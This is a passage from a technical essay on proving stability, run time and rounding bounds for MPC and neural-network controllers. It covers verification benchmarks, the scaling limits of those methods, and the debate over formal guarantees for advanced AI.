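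The MPC proof requires no search of the state space, and its guarantee survives changes to the weights in the cost function as long as the terminal conditions still hold. A learned certificate holds for only one set of network weights. However, the learned methods apply to controllers that do not come from an optimisation problem, and they can include an observer. They do not automatically allow for disturbances. Yang and colleagues, for example, assume that only the initial conditions are uncertain.

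### Designing for the proof

Changing the optimisation problem fixed the unstable MPC for the tripling plant. Certified training similarly changes the problem that the learner solves, so that its solution comes with a proof.

Some of the ingredients are the same as in MPC. Joint training from random weights often fails, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train their network to imitate an LQR, the simple controller usually used to derive MPC's terminal conditions. The form of a PLNet guarantees that $V$ is positive, as positive weights in the cost do for MPC.

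Both approaches also have drawbacks. A terminal constraint excludes states that the controller could have handled. Yang and colleagues penalise large weights, which makes their networks less steep and easier to bound but also less flexible. But a restriction can sometimes help. In single runs on the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli lowered the PLNet's upper constant $\nu$ from 16 to 1, and the certified area rose from 232 to 1,511. They warn that too tight a limit can make training fail.

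Explicit MPC and certified training differ in when stability is guaranteed. In explicit MPC, terminal conditions imply stability before anyone computes any region of the table, whereas certified training only makes a proof more likely. In the hardest case of Shi and colleagues, 6% of the boxes were still unverified when training ended, and the verifier had to check 2.7 billion smaller boxes to verify them. If verification fails, the only remedy they offer is to train for longer and try again.

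## What can be guaranteed about memory, run time and rounding errors?

The stability proofs described so far assume that the processor computes the control law exactly and delivers the input on time. Whether it does depends on the program, the processor and the number format. Engineers who use explicit MPC therefore set limits on memory and time per step first, and accept only controllers that provably stay within them.

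In *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021), the motor controller has 32.77 kilobytes of program memory. The table and code together take 15.94 kilobytes with a horizon of two steps (13 regions) and 30.01 kilobytes with three steps (59 regions). Each region therefore takes about 0.3 kilobytes and the code about 12, so the three-step version leaves room for only about nine more regions, and longer horizons do not fit. The two controllers performed almost equally well, so the shorter horizon was the better choice.

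### Making a table smaller or faster

A program that checks regions in sequence may have to check the whole table. *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree* (Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad, 2003) arranges the search as a tree instead. Each node tests which side of a flat boundary the state lies on, which rules out the regions on the other side. A perfectly balanced tree would find one of 437 regions in 9 tests and one of 2,528 in 12. Real trees are often deeper, because a boundary can cut through regions, which then appear on both sides. Still, the depth of the finished tree gives a firm limit on the number of operations.

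The tree computes the same control law as the table, so the stability proof still holds, but the tree is hard to build. Karg and Lucia found that search trees saved about a quarter of the memory, but they could not compute the trees for horizons of three steps or more.

Merging also leaves the control law unchanged. *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Polyhedral Piecewise Affine Systems* (Geyer, Torrisi and Morari, 2008) joins regions that share a formula into as few convex regions as possible. The two-step version of the hand-solved controller has five regions, but it applies $u_0 = -1$ both between $5/3$ and $3$ and beyond $3$. Merging these two regions, and separately their two mirror images, leaves three. However, the merged table no longer contains the full plans, and the piecewise-quadratic Lyapunov function comes from those plans, so an engineer who wants to show the certificate has to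 keep the original table.

A lattice form does away with the region search. It combines the affine formulas using only minima and maxima. For the one-step hand-solved controller, it is

$$u(x) = \max\!\left(-1,\; \min\!\left(1,\, -\tfrac{x}{2}\right)\right).$$

Every continuous piecewise-affine function has a lattice form, and an exact one keeps the guarantee. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds one from sampled formulas for a satellite with seven states and four inputs, for which the usual methods could not produce the full table. An evaluation took 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 6 milliseconds for online MPC, and the satellite used the same amount of fuel. But the stability proof assumes that the samples include every affine formula and that the lattice matches the MPC law exactly. The two controllers differed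 slightly in simulation, so the proof probably does not cover the lattice that was tested.

Other simplifications change the control law on purpose. Karg and Lucia kept the regions of a short-horizon table and refitted the formulas to imitate a controller with a longer horizon. This fixes the memory needed in advance, but the original stability proof no longer applies.

*Stabilizing Polynomial Approximation of Explicit MPC* (Kvasnica, Löfberg and Fikar, 2011) replaces the table with a single polynomial and makes stability a condition of the fit. This is possible because many inputs besides the optimal one lower the Lyapunov function. For the plant $x^+ = x + u$ and a positive state, any input between $-2x$ and $0$ lowers $|x|$. For states from $-4$ to $4$, the formula $u = -x/4$ always lies between those values and stays within the input limit of 1. The loop is still provably stable, with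 one stored number instead of the table's eight. However, it converges more slowly, because the state shrinks by a quarter per step near the target instead of by half.

Polynomials have few coefficients only when there are few states. In the form that Karg and Lucia used for comparison, a polynomial of degree 3 has $4^n$ coefficients per input for $n$ states, which is 256 for four states and over a million for ten.

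### Counting a solver's steps in advance

Online MPC needs no table, but its solver must finish in time from every state. A common type, the active-set solver, keeps a working set of constraints that it treats as active. It solves the linear equations for that set, checks the result, adds or removes one constraint, and repeats. In theory the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the number of planned inputs, but in practice it is usually far smaller.

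*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) shows how to compute the exact sequence of working sets for every state. In the two-step hand-solved problem, for example, suppose the solver starts with an empty working set and always adds the most violated constraint. For $x \ge 0$, the first solution is $u_0 = -0.6x$ and $u_1 = -0.2x$, and the solver stops there if $x \le 5/3$. Otherwise it adds the limit on $u_0$ and gets $u_1 = -(x-1)/2$. It stops there if $x \le 3$, and otherwise adds the limit on $u_1$ and finishes. Negative states are symmetric, so the solver needs at most three rounds from any state.

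Each decision depends on comparisons between functions of the state. These functions are affine here, so every decision cuts the state space along flat boundaries. For some solvers, Arnström and Axehill also need curved boundaries. The result is a list of regions, and the solver takes the same sequence of steps for every state in a region.

*Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) uses measurements to get from the number of solver steps to an execution time. Within a region, the state changes the numbers in the solver's equations, but not the instructions that the processor executes or the memory addresses that it reads. All states in the region therefore take equally long, so it is enough to time one problem from each region on the actual processor. The longest of these times is the exact worst-case execution time.

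Some tests are unnecessary. In the two-step example, the solver's steps for $x = 2$ are the first steps it takes for $x = 4$, so two test problems, at $x = 4$ and $x = -4$, cover all five regions.

Arnström and colleagues tried this on a pendulum on a cart, with a horizon of ten steps and 20 constraints. The analysis took 14 seconds and produced 89,149 test problems, which the microcontroller solved in about ten minutes. The slowest problem took 136,809 processor cycles, or 1.6 milliseconds at 84 megahertz (the paper prints gigahertz). They then timed the solver on a million random states, and each took exactly the predicted number of cycles. A commercial program called aiT, which derives a bound from the code and a model of the processor, gave 5.7 million cycles. That is about 40 times the actual worst case, so an engineer who relied on it would have bought a much faster chip than necessary.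 But aiT works for any kind of program, whereas the exact method works only for certain solvers.

The next table shows how the effort grows with the horizon. The test problems are those left after dropping the unnecessary ones.

| Horizon | Test problems | Time for analysis and tests | Worst-case run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 900 | 6 s | 0.6 ms |
| 8 | 8,236 | 1 min | 1.0 ms |
| 10 | 52,637 | 6 min | 1.6 ms |
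| 12 | 261,341 | 34 min | 2.7 ms |
| 14 | 1,020,459 | 2.7 h | 3.8 ms |

The run time rises less than sevenfold, while the number of tests rises more than a thousandfold. The regions multiply much as they do in an explicit MPC table. There can be more of them, because a solver may reach the same active set in different ways. With one bounded input and ten steps, at most 59,049 active sets are possible, but there are 89,149 regions before pruning. The advantage is that only the engineer's computer has to store these regions, not the machine.

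The guarantee holds only if the processor starts each solve in the same internal state and nothing interrupts the solver. Arnström and colleagues ensured the same starting state by clearing the processor's instruction cache. The code must also avoid shortcuts that depend on the numbers, such as a search for a minimum that runs faster when the numbers are in a certain order.

### A solver with a fixed number of steps

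The analysis of an active-set solver applies to one set of cost and model matrices. If these change while the machine runs, as they do when a controller keeps updating a linear model of a nonlinear plant, the certificate no longer applies. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, avoid the problem with a solver whose number of iterations depends only on the number of constraints $n$ and the chosen accuracy $\epsilon$:

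$$\left\lceil \frac{\log\frac{n+1}{\epsilon}}{-\log\left(1-\frac{0.414213}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)} \right\rceil .$$

EIQP is an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum from inside the limits rather than by guessing which ones are active. Every iteration shrinks the remaining error by the same factor, the expression in the lower parentheses, so the number of iterations can be calculated exactly. Most other solvers let the user set a maximum number of iterations, which caps the run time but not the error when the solver stops.

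EIQP's fixed iteration count is high. It is 122 for ten constraints and an accuracy of $10^{-6}$. For a pendulum problem with ten constraints, Arnström and Axehill (2022), in *Lift, Partition, and Project*, found that an active-set solver never needs more than 8 iterations in exact arithmetic. The two solvers do different amounts of work per iteration, so the ratio of these counts is only a rough guide to their relative run times.

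Wu and colleagues used the solver to choose a horizon for a model of a fighter aircraft that needs a new input every 50 milliseconds. On a desktop computer, solving took 8.7 milliseconds with a horizon of ten steps, 47.6 with twenty and 86.3 with twenty-five. Twenty steps would just fit, but the aircraft slightly exceeded its limits in simulation with horizons of fifteen steps or more. They explain that longer horizons make the problem more numerically sensitive and would require a smaller $\epsilon$, which would take more time. They recommend ten steps.

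Within the same number of iterations, the solver can also report that a problem has no solution, which leaves time to switch to a backup controller. A follow-up, *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (Wu and Braatz, 2025), reduces the growth in computing work from $n^{3.5}$ to $n^3$. Wu and Braatz note that certificates of this kind require a processor with predictable timing.

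### How long a network takes

An ordinary feedforward network is the easiest case because it performs the same operations for every state. The network that Karg and Lucia trained for their spring-coupled masses always performs 210 multiplications, 210 additions and 36 comparisons with zero. If the code computes $\max(0,a)$ without a branch, all states belong to a single region in the sense of Arnström and colleagues. One timing run is then enough, under the same conditions on the processor, whereas the pendulum's solver needed 89,149.

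Measurements support this. *Deep Neural Network NMPC for Computationally Tractable Optimal Power Management* (2024) compares a network with the online nonlinear MPC that it imitates, on a computer for hybrid cars. The MPC took 18 milliseconds on average and 179 milliseconds at worst, while the network took between 0.063 and 0.072 milliseconds. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) reports that a controller for steering a kite took 32.1 milliseconds on average and 33.0 milliseconds at most on a low-cost microcontroller. The program that estimates the kite's state adds up to 30 milliseconds. Delay can also make a loop less stable, so the paper's 1,388 simulated scenarios applied every input 65 milliseconds late.

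In a widely cited comparison, *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data*, Maddalena, Moraes and colleagues (2019) reduced a controller's evaluation time from 12.9 to 1.5 milliseconds and its memory from 518 to 17 kilobytes. Schwan and colleagues cite these figures to show how much a network saves over a table. The plant is a power converter with four states and three inputs, not two states and one input as Schwan and colleagues describe it.

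More importantly, the network in this comparison is not a feedforward network. One of its layers solves a small quadratic program,

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \lVert Lz + Fx + f \rVert^2 + \epsilon \lVert z \rVert^2 ,$$

and training adjusts $L$, $F$ and $f$ along with the rest of the network. To run the controller, Maddalena and colleagues convert this layer into an explicit table. The comparison is therefore between a table of 2,337 regions and one of 56, and the smaller one still needs a region search. Schwan and colleagues ran a controller of the same design on a microcontroller, and its run time varied between 22.0 and 27.5 microseconds.

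The design is still a good example of setting a budget before training. Each entry of $z$ is either zero or positive, so a layer with six entries has at most $2^6 = 64$ regions, regardless of how training turns out. Engineers can check stability afterwards because the layer's optimality conditions are polynomial inequalities. The smaller table has a steady-state error of 1.25%, but switching to a linear law near the target could remove it.

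For feedforward networks, then, proving properties of the controller becomes the hard part instead of running it, as it did for Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft.

### Rounding in solvers and tables

Processors store numbers with a limited number of digits. In an active-set solver, a small rounding error can make a satisfied constraint look violated. The solver then adds or removes the wrong constraint and may repeat the same steps forever. A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic would still give a finite bound on the run time.

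Arnström and Axehill extend their analysis to such errors. They treat the error at each step as an extra unknown within given limits, and keep every decision that some permitted error could cause. The regions then overlap, because the same state can lead to different sequences. For the pendulum problem with ten constraints, they varied the size of the error and the tolerance, which is the amount of constraint violation the solver accepts. The table gives the worst-case number of iterations, with a cut-off at 15.

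| Tolerance | No error | Error up to $10^{-4}$ | Error up to $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 8 | not finished | not finished |
| $10^{-4}$ | 8 | 9 | not finished |
| $10^{-3}$ | 7 | 8 | 11 |

A strict tolerance makes the solver less reliable if the arithmetic is not precise enough to meet it. The solver could instead stop after 8 iterations even if it has not met the tolerance, since the analysis also bounds the remaining violation. However, Arnström and Axehill assume the size of the rounding error rather than deriving it, so someone still has to derive it for the particular solver and number format.

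Rounding is less dangerous in a table, because neighbouring formulas agree at their shared boundary. If the hand-solved controller stores its boundary as $2.03$ instead of $2$, it also applies $-x/2$ between $2$ and $2.03$, and the input is off by at most $0.015$. Knyazev, Zhu and Di Cairano (2015), in *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis*, generalised this argument into a bound that engineers can use to choose the number of bits.

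They tested it on a double integrator whose input lies between $-1$ and $1$. With 12-bit numbers, 5 of them for the fraction, the input was off by up to about 0.1 at random states. Near certain boundaries, it was off by up to 0.15, so random tests had missed the worst cases. The bounds there were between 0.19 and 0.26. With 16 bits, 9 of them for the fraction, the largest error at random states fell to about 0.02. A boundary between regions with similar formulas can be stored with fewer bits, but the formulas should get more bits because the controller evaluates only one of them per step.

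Rounding can also leave some states without an entry in the table. If two regions store separately rounded copies of their shared boundary, a narrow gap may open between them, and no entry covers the states in that gap. In a search tree, every state still reaches an entry because each test has just two outcomes.

### Rounding in networks

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the machine runs it in floating-point arithmetic. The hand-built network $u(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{x}{2}+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{x}{2}-1)$ shows that the floating-point output can be far from the exact one.

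The common 16-bit floating-point format cannot represent odd numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. At $x = 4096$, one unit should output 2,049, but the processor rounds this to 2,048. The other unit outputs exactly 2,047. The input is then $1 - 2048 + 2047 = 0$ instead of $-1$, and the state never moves. The Lyapunov function $|x|$ proves convergence from this state only in exact arithmetic. The lattice form of the same controller gives the correct $-1$.

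Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this also happens in practice. They searched for and found inputs that fool an image classifier where a verifier had reported that none existed. To avoid such errors, a verifier has to round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and also allow for rounding in the network. Even then, it cannot prove convergence close to the target, where a Lyapunov function falls by less than the rounding error.

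Quantised networks replace floating-point numbers with short integers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and time. Integer sums are exact as long as they don't overflow, so the network gives the same output on every processor, and a verifier can model it exactly. But Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found that a classifier can be robust at one number of bits and not at a higher one, so a proof for the original network, or for a different number of bits, does not carry over to the quantised network that runs.

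Quantisation also makes exact verification harder in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe this is harder than verifying a real-valued ReLU network, which is NP-complete. If the network imitates a tube MPC, engineers can instead bound how much quantisation changes the control input and let the tube absorb the difference, which uses up some of its margin.

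### Keeping controllers small enough to verify

A network's run time is easy to bound, so the difficulty of proving that it behaves correctly is often what limits its size. One response is to replace the trained network with something simpler. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present VIPER, a program that trains a decision tree to imitate a network, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. Their trees performed as well as the original networks on two versions of the video game Pong and on a cart-pole. They proved that one tree never loses a simplified Pong and that another keeps the cart-pole stable.

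These tasks suit trees because a few distinct actions are enough. A tree with constant outputs handles smooth control less well. To imitate $u = -x/2$ on the interval from $-2$ to $2$ with an error of at most 0.1, a tree needs ten leaves. With four states and ten intervals for each, it would need 10,000. Such a controller may also never settle. If the input is $-0.1$ for states just above zero and $0.1$ for states just below, a state of $0.05$ moves to $-0.05$ and back forever. Affine formulas in the leaves solve this, and the result is an explicit MPC table with a search tree, except that its entries come from training.

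Another response is to keep the network but train it so that fewer units can switch, so the mixed-integer program has fewer 0-1 variables. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a training penalty for units that might switch. This made verification of image classifiers 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gain from removing small weights, with a small loss of accuracy.

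Preventing switches may harm a controller more, because some of them represent real limits. If neither unit of the hand-built network could switch between $-4$ and $4$, the controller would be affine there. The fastest affine controller that converges to zero and respects the input limit on that range is $u = -x/4$, the same formula as the stabilising polynomial. From a state of 1, it takes 17 steps to come within 0.01 of the target, while the original controller takes 7.

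## Where does scaling break these methods?

Most of the controllers certified so far take only a few numbers as input, contain at most a few hundred units, and act on a plant with known equations. Many controllers that people want to certify don't meet one of these conditions, and the methods fail for different reasons depending on which one. For example, a larger network gives the verifier more cases to check, while with camera input there is no clear set of inputs to check.

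### Larger networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in the worst case. Like the hardness proofs for counting regions, this one turns a logical formula into a network. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the clause "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$" becomes

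$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - p - q - (1-r)\big).$$

This equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Another unit for each variable can exclude values strictly between 0 and 1, because $p - \mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)$ is zero on $[0,1]$ only at $p=0$ and $p=1$. The formula can then be true exactly when all the clauses can equal 1 at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 networks of this kind, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every assignment of true and false could take $2^{100}$ attempts, or about $10^{30}$. Yet four of the thirteen tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks, with about 100 seconds allowed for each. The theorem rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, but it does not predict how long a particular network will take to verify.

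The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, each with a proof or a counterexample. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov test for a planar quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
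| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 18 |

Verifiers have improved a great deal. The ACAS Xu questions originally took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 within two minutes per question.

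The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Each VGGNet16 question covers small changes to a single photograph, and most units probably can't switch on or off within that range. The Lyapunov network is half a million times smaller, but its questions cover whole rings of states around the target. Only two tools settled all 80 of these questions, and no other tool proved any.

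The traffic-sign networks restrict weights or unit outputs to $+1$ and $-1$, an extreme form of quantisation. The tools settled 36 questions about these networks, all by finding counterexamples rather than proving that a property held. Certified training helps, but verifiers can still run out of time. In tests on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

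### More steps and more states

These competition questions mostly concern one pass through a network. In a closed loop, the verifier has to follow the state through many passes, and the controllers it can handle are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 closed loops. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, yet some of the problems are still unsolved.

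These methods break down over long horizons mainly because the set computed for one step is the starting set for the next, so every overestimate carries forward. Suppose a plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. A tool that stores sets as upright boxes must enclose the rotated square in a new box, with sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set, and after forty it is about a million times as wide. Real tools use more flexible shapes that can rotate with the set, but small errors still compound. If each step adds 1% to the width, the computed set is 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500.

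One of the benchmarks, a cart-pole, requires 500 steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the pole has to be almost motionless from the eighth second to the tenth. No tool proved this for the full set of starting states. A tool called CORA proved it only after its developers shrank the set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

A spacecraft docking problem has only four states, linear dynamics and 40 steps, yet nobody has solved it in its original form. The spacecraft must keep its speed below $0.2 + 0.002054\,d$ metres per second at a distance of $d$ metres from its target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this curved constraint, whereas the developers of the verification tool CORA report that their computed set of reachable states grew explosively, although simulated runs looked stable. Both seem to matter, given the starting conditions. At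 the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s, a margin of less than 2%, so even a slight overestimate of the speed crosses the limit. The developers of another tool, JuliaReach, proved safety after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the fastest start to 0.198 m/s.

More states also mean more pieces when a tool has to split the starting set. For a quadrotor with 12 states, CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, needed 1,024 pieces and 58 minutes to cover five seconds of flight. CORA took 33 seconds, while JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six directions. The other six states, which describe the drone's tilt and rotation, start at exactly zero even in the full problem. If each of them also covered a range and a tool split every one of those ranges in half, there would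 be 64 times as many pieces.

Training can also make a controller easier to verify. In a benchmark where a robot drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. But the results changed very little between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, even though JuliaReach became two to three times faster on several problems.

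### Plants with curved dynamics

Region-by-region proofs for MPC tables rely on a linear plant, which keeps the closed loop affine in each region. Most real plants have equations with sines or products of states, such as a car's speed times the cosine of its heading. The controller may still be affine within a region, but the closed loop is not, so the set of next states has curved sides that linear programs can't describe exactly.

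Verifiers enclose a curve between simpler functions. On an interval of width $w$, the tightest pair of parallel lines around $x^2$ is $w^2/4$ apart. Halving the interval makes the gap four times smaller, and with one state it only doubles the number of intervals. A gap of $0.01$ requires intervals no wider than $0.2$, or five per unit of length. If every state needed the same resolution, a box with sides of length 1 would need $5^6 = 15{,}625$ pieces with six states and about 244 million with twelve.

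In the Lyapunov benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, a ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's nonlinear equations, which makes the whole closed loop piecewise affine again. The proof then applies to the system with the network in it, and a separate analysis has to bound the difference between the network and the real equations.

A proof also depends on how the model represents time. For a single pendulum, three tools in the ARCH competition proved that the angle stays in the permitted range from 0.5 seconds onwards, assuming that the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously. The property is false under that assumption, and immrax's developers show a simulated run that violates it.

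### Controllers that act on camera images

A proof about a controller that reads the state directly begins with a set of states such as $|x| \le 2$. The set is compact, meaning it is bounded and includes its boundary. A few numbers describe it, and the plant could be in any state in it.

A colour image of 32 by 56 pixels consists of 5,376 numbers. The set of all such images is compact, but almost all of it is noise, on which no one would expect a controller to steer correctly. The images that a camera could record from a given position form a tiny, irregular part of this set, because they also depend on the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens. There is no established way to describe these realistic images mathematically, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024).

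Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model of it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for a taxiing aircraft like Vincent and Schwager's. The method has three steps:

1. Train a generator network $g(x,z)$ to produce realistic images from the aircraft's state $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, which stands for everything else that affects the picture.
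2. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network takes $x$ and $z$ as inputs, and both have simple ranges.
3. Verify the closed loop for every $x$ and $z$ in those ranges, using the methods for controllers that read the state.

The result guarantees that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large set of starting states.

The computation can become easy with so few inputs. One set of questions in VNN-COMP 2026 concerns a combined network of this kind with four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions.

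Using the generator adds the assumption that, for every image the camera records in state $x$, some $z$ in the chosen range produces an image to which the controller reacts in nearly the same way. A proof can tolerate the remaining difference if it is small enough, just as it can tolerate the error of a network that imitates an MPC. Engineers can compute the worst-case imitation error because the network and the MPC are both known functions. But they have no formula for the real camera, so they can only estimate the difference from a sample of photographs. The 2021 paper uses a recall metric to compare how well different generators cover the real images. A better score makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

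A geometric model relies less on training data. For the MetaRoom questions in the same competition, researchers scanned rooms as dense clouds of points and calculated what a camera would record as it moved or turned slightly. They then set a lower and an upper bound for each pixel and asked whether an image classifier's answer could change within those bounds. The best tools settled 99 of 100 questions, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Because each pixel is bounded separately, the bounds also allow images that no camera movement could produce. The method instead assumes that the room still looks as it did during the scan.

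### Language models and agents

For language models, the mathematics of the network is the first difficulty. Most of them are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention mixes information from different positions in the text. At each position $i$, it computes

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m}},$$

where the vectors $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are linear functions of the layer's input. The formula multiplies these vectors together, takes exponentials and divides. There is normally no region in which the result is affine, and the smooth activation functions in most language models add more curvature. Bound propagation still works, but every product and exponential loosens the bounds.

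The vision transformers in the table above indicate what size of network verifiers can handle. They have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 questions, which allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed almost every question with a known counterexample, so false claims of proof would rarely be caught. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even a small language model with 500 million parameters is more than 6,000 times larger than these transformers.

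The set of inputs is easier to define for text than for images, since it is every sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to some length. But the set is enormous. The Qwen2 language models have 151,936 tokens, which gives more than $10^{51}$ sequences of ten tokens. Specifying what should be true of the output is harder, because a requirement such as "the answer does not mislead the user" is not a formula like "the control input never exceeds 1", and people disagree about which answers would meet it.

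The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 shows what researchers can currently prove about text classifiers. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated many variants of each sentence and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of variants and asked whether a separate network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, classifies every point in the box correctly. The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. However, a new variant may fall outside the box, and some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

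An agent that sends e-mails or changes software operates in a closed loop, but its "plant" includes the people who read its messages and the programs it changes, and nobody has equations for how they will respond. Without such equations, we cannot compute the next state at which to evaluate a Lyapunov function.

### Regions inside large networks

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues studied the activation regions of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model. They were trying to understand these large networks rather than prove anything about them. The networks have far too many regions, which the paper calls polytopes, to list, so the researchers recorded which neurons were on for many inputs and grouped similar patterns together.

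Many groups had a recognisable meaning, such as different words for the patients in a medical trial. In InceptionV1, the boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and larger in later layers. Black and colleagues also expected the classifier's answer to change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true, because the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse when they scaled up the signals inside the network. They are unsure whether the insight is worth the extra complexity.

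Regions larger than activation regions may be more useful to analyze. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the internal signal of language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. With unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed almost constant, changed abruptly, and then stayed almost constant again. In one of the models, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer had switched by the end of the path. One "stable region" therefore seems to contain a huge number of activation regions that behave almost alike. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training.

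A verifier that could work with stable regions would have far fewer cases to check. But no one has a formula for their boundaries, and the output inside them is only roughly constant. Janiak and colleagues also call their evidence about the size of the regions indirect, and found that the Gemma family of models did not fit the pattern. Sampling points along a line cannot exclude a narrow region between them where the model behaves differently.

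The last step of a language model does have an exact and meaningful division into regions. The model gives each possible next token a score that is affine in the final internal signal, and picks the token with the highest score. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) show that the signals for which a given token scores highest form one convex cell. As in an MPC table, knowing the cell is enough to know what the system will do. But the cells describe only the final layer, and Ma and Wolfinger say that transformers as a whole are considerably harder to describe geometrically than ReLU networks.

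*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of affine regions in an idealised transformer whose attention is piecewise linear. The bounds depend on both the network and the length of the text. An engineer can compute an MPC table once, but would need a separate list of regions for each length of text given to such a transformer.

### Could proofs still make advanced AI safe?

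David Dalrymple and colleagues think this kind of guarantee is worth pursuing for advanced AI, and in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) they describe a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. In a control problem, the three parts are the plant's equations, the constraints and the method that finds a certificate. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They argue that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe above some level of risk or capability.

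Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a model and not to the physical world. The threats people most want to exclude involve human bodies and societies, which he sees no prospect of modelling accurately enough. On this view, a faster verifier would not help much, because the obstacle is the accuracy of the model.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not predict everything. It could assume only a limit on what people might do, just as tube MPC assumes only a limit on the size of disturbances. But the wider the limit, the less freedom the controller has to act, as happened with the tripling plant when disturbances were large. A limit wide enough to cover everything people might do could rule out every useful action.

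In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest working with many possible world models at once. They bound the probability of harm by searching for models that are both plausible given the evidence and pessimistic about an action. This means they don't need to pick one correct model in advance, but the candidates must still include the true model or one close enough to it.

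Dickson's objection seems right for agents with open-ended tasks. Even the proof for the taxiing aircraft depends on an unproved assumption about images, and a runway is much simpler than a hospital or a market. The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks where engineers already trust their equations. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme launched under Dalrymple, has aimed at such applications, including managing electricity grids.

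### What cheaper proofs change

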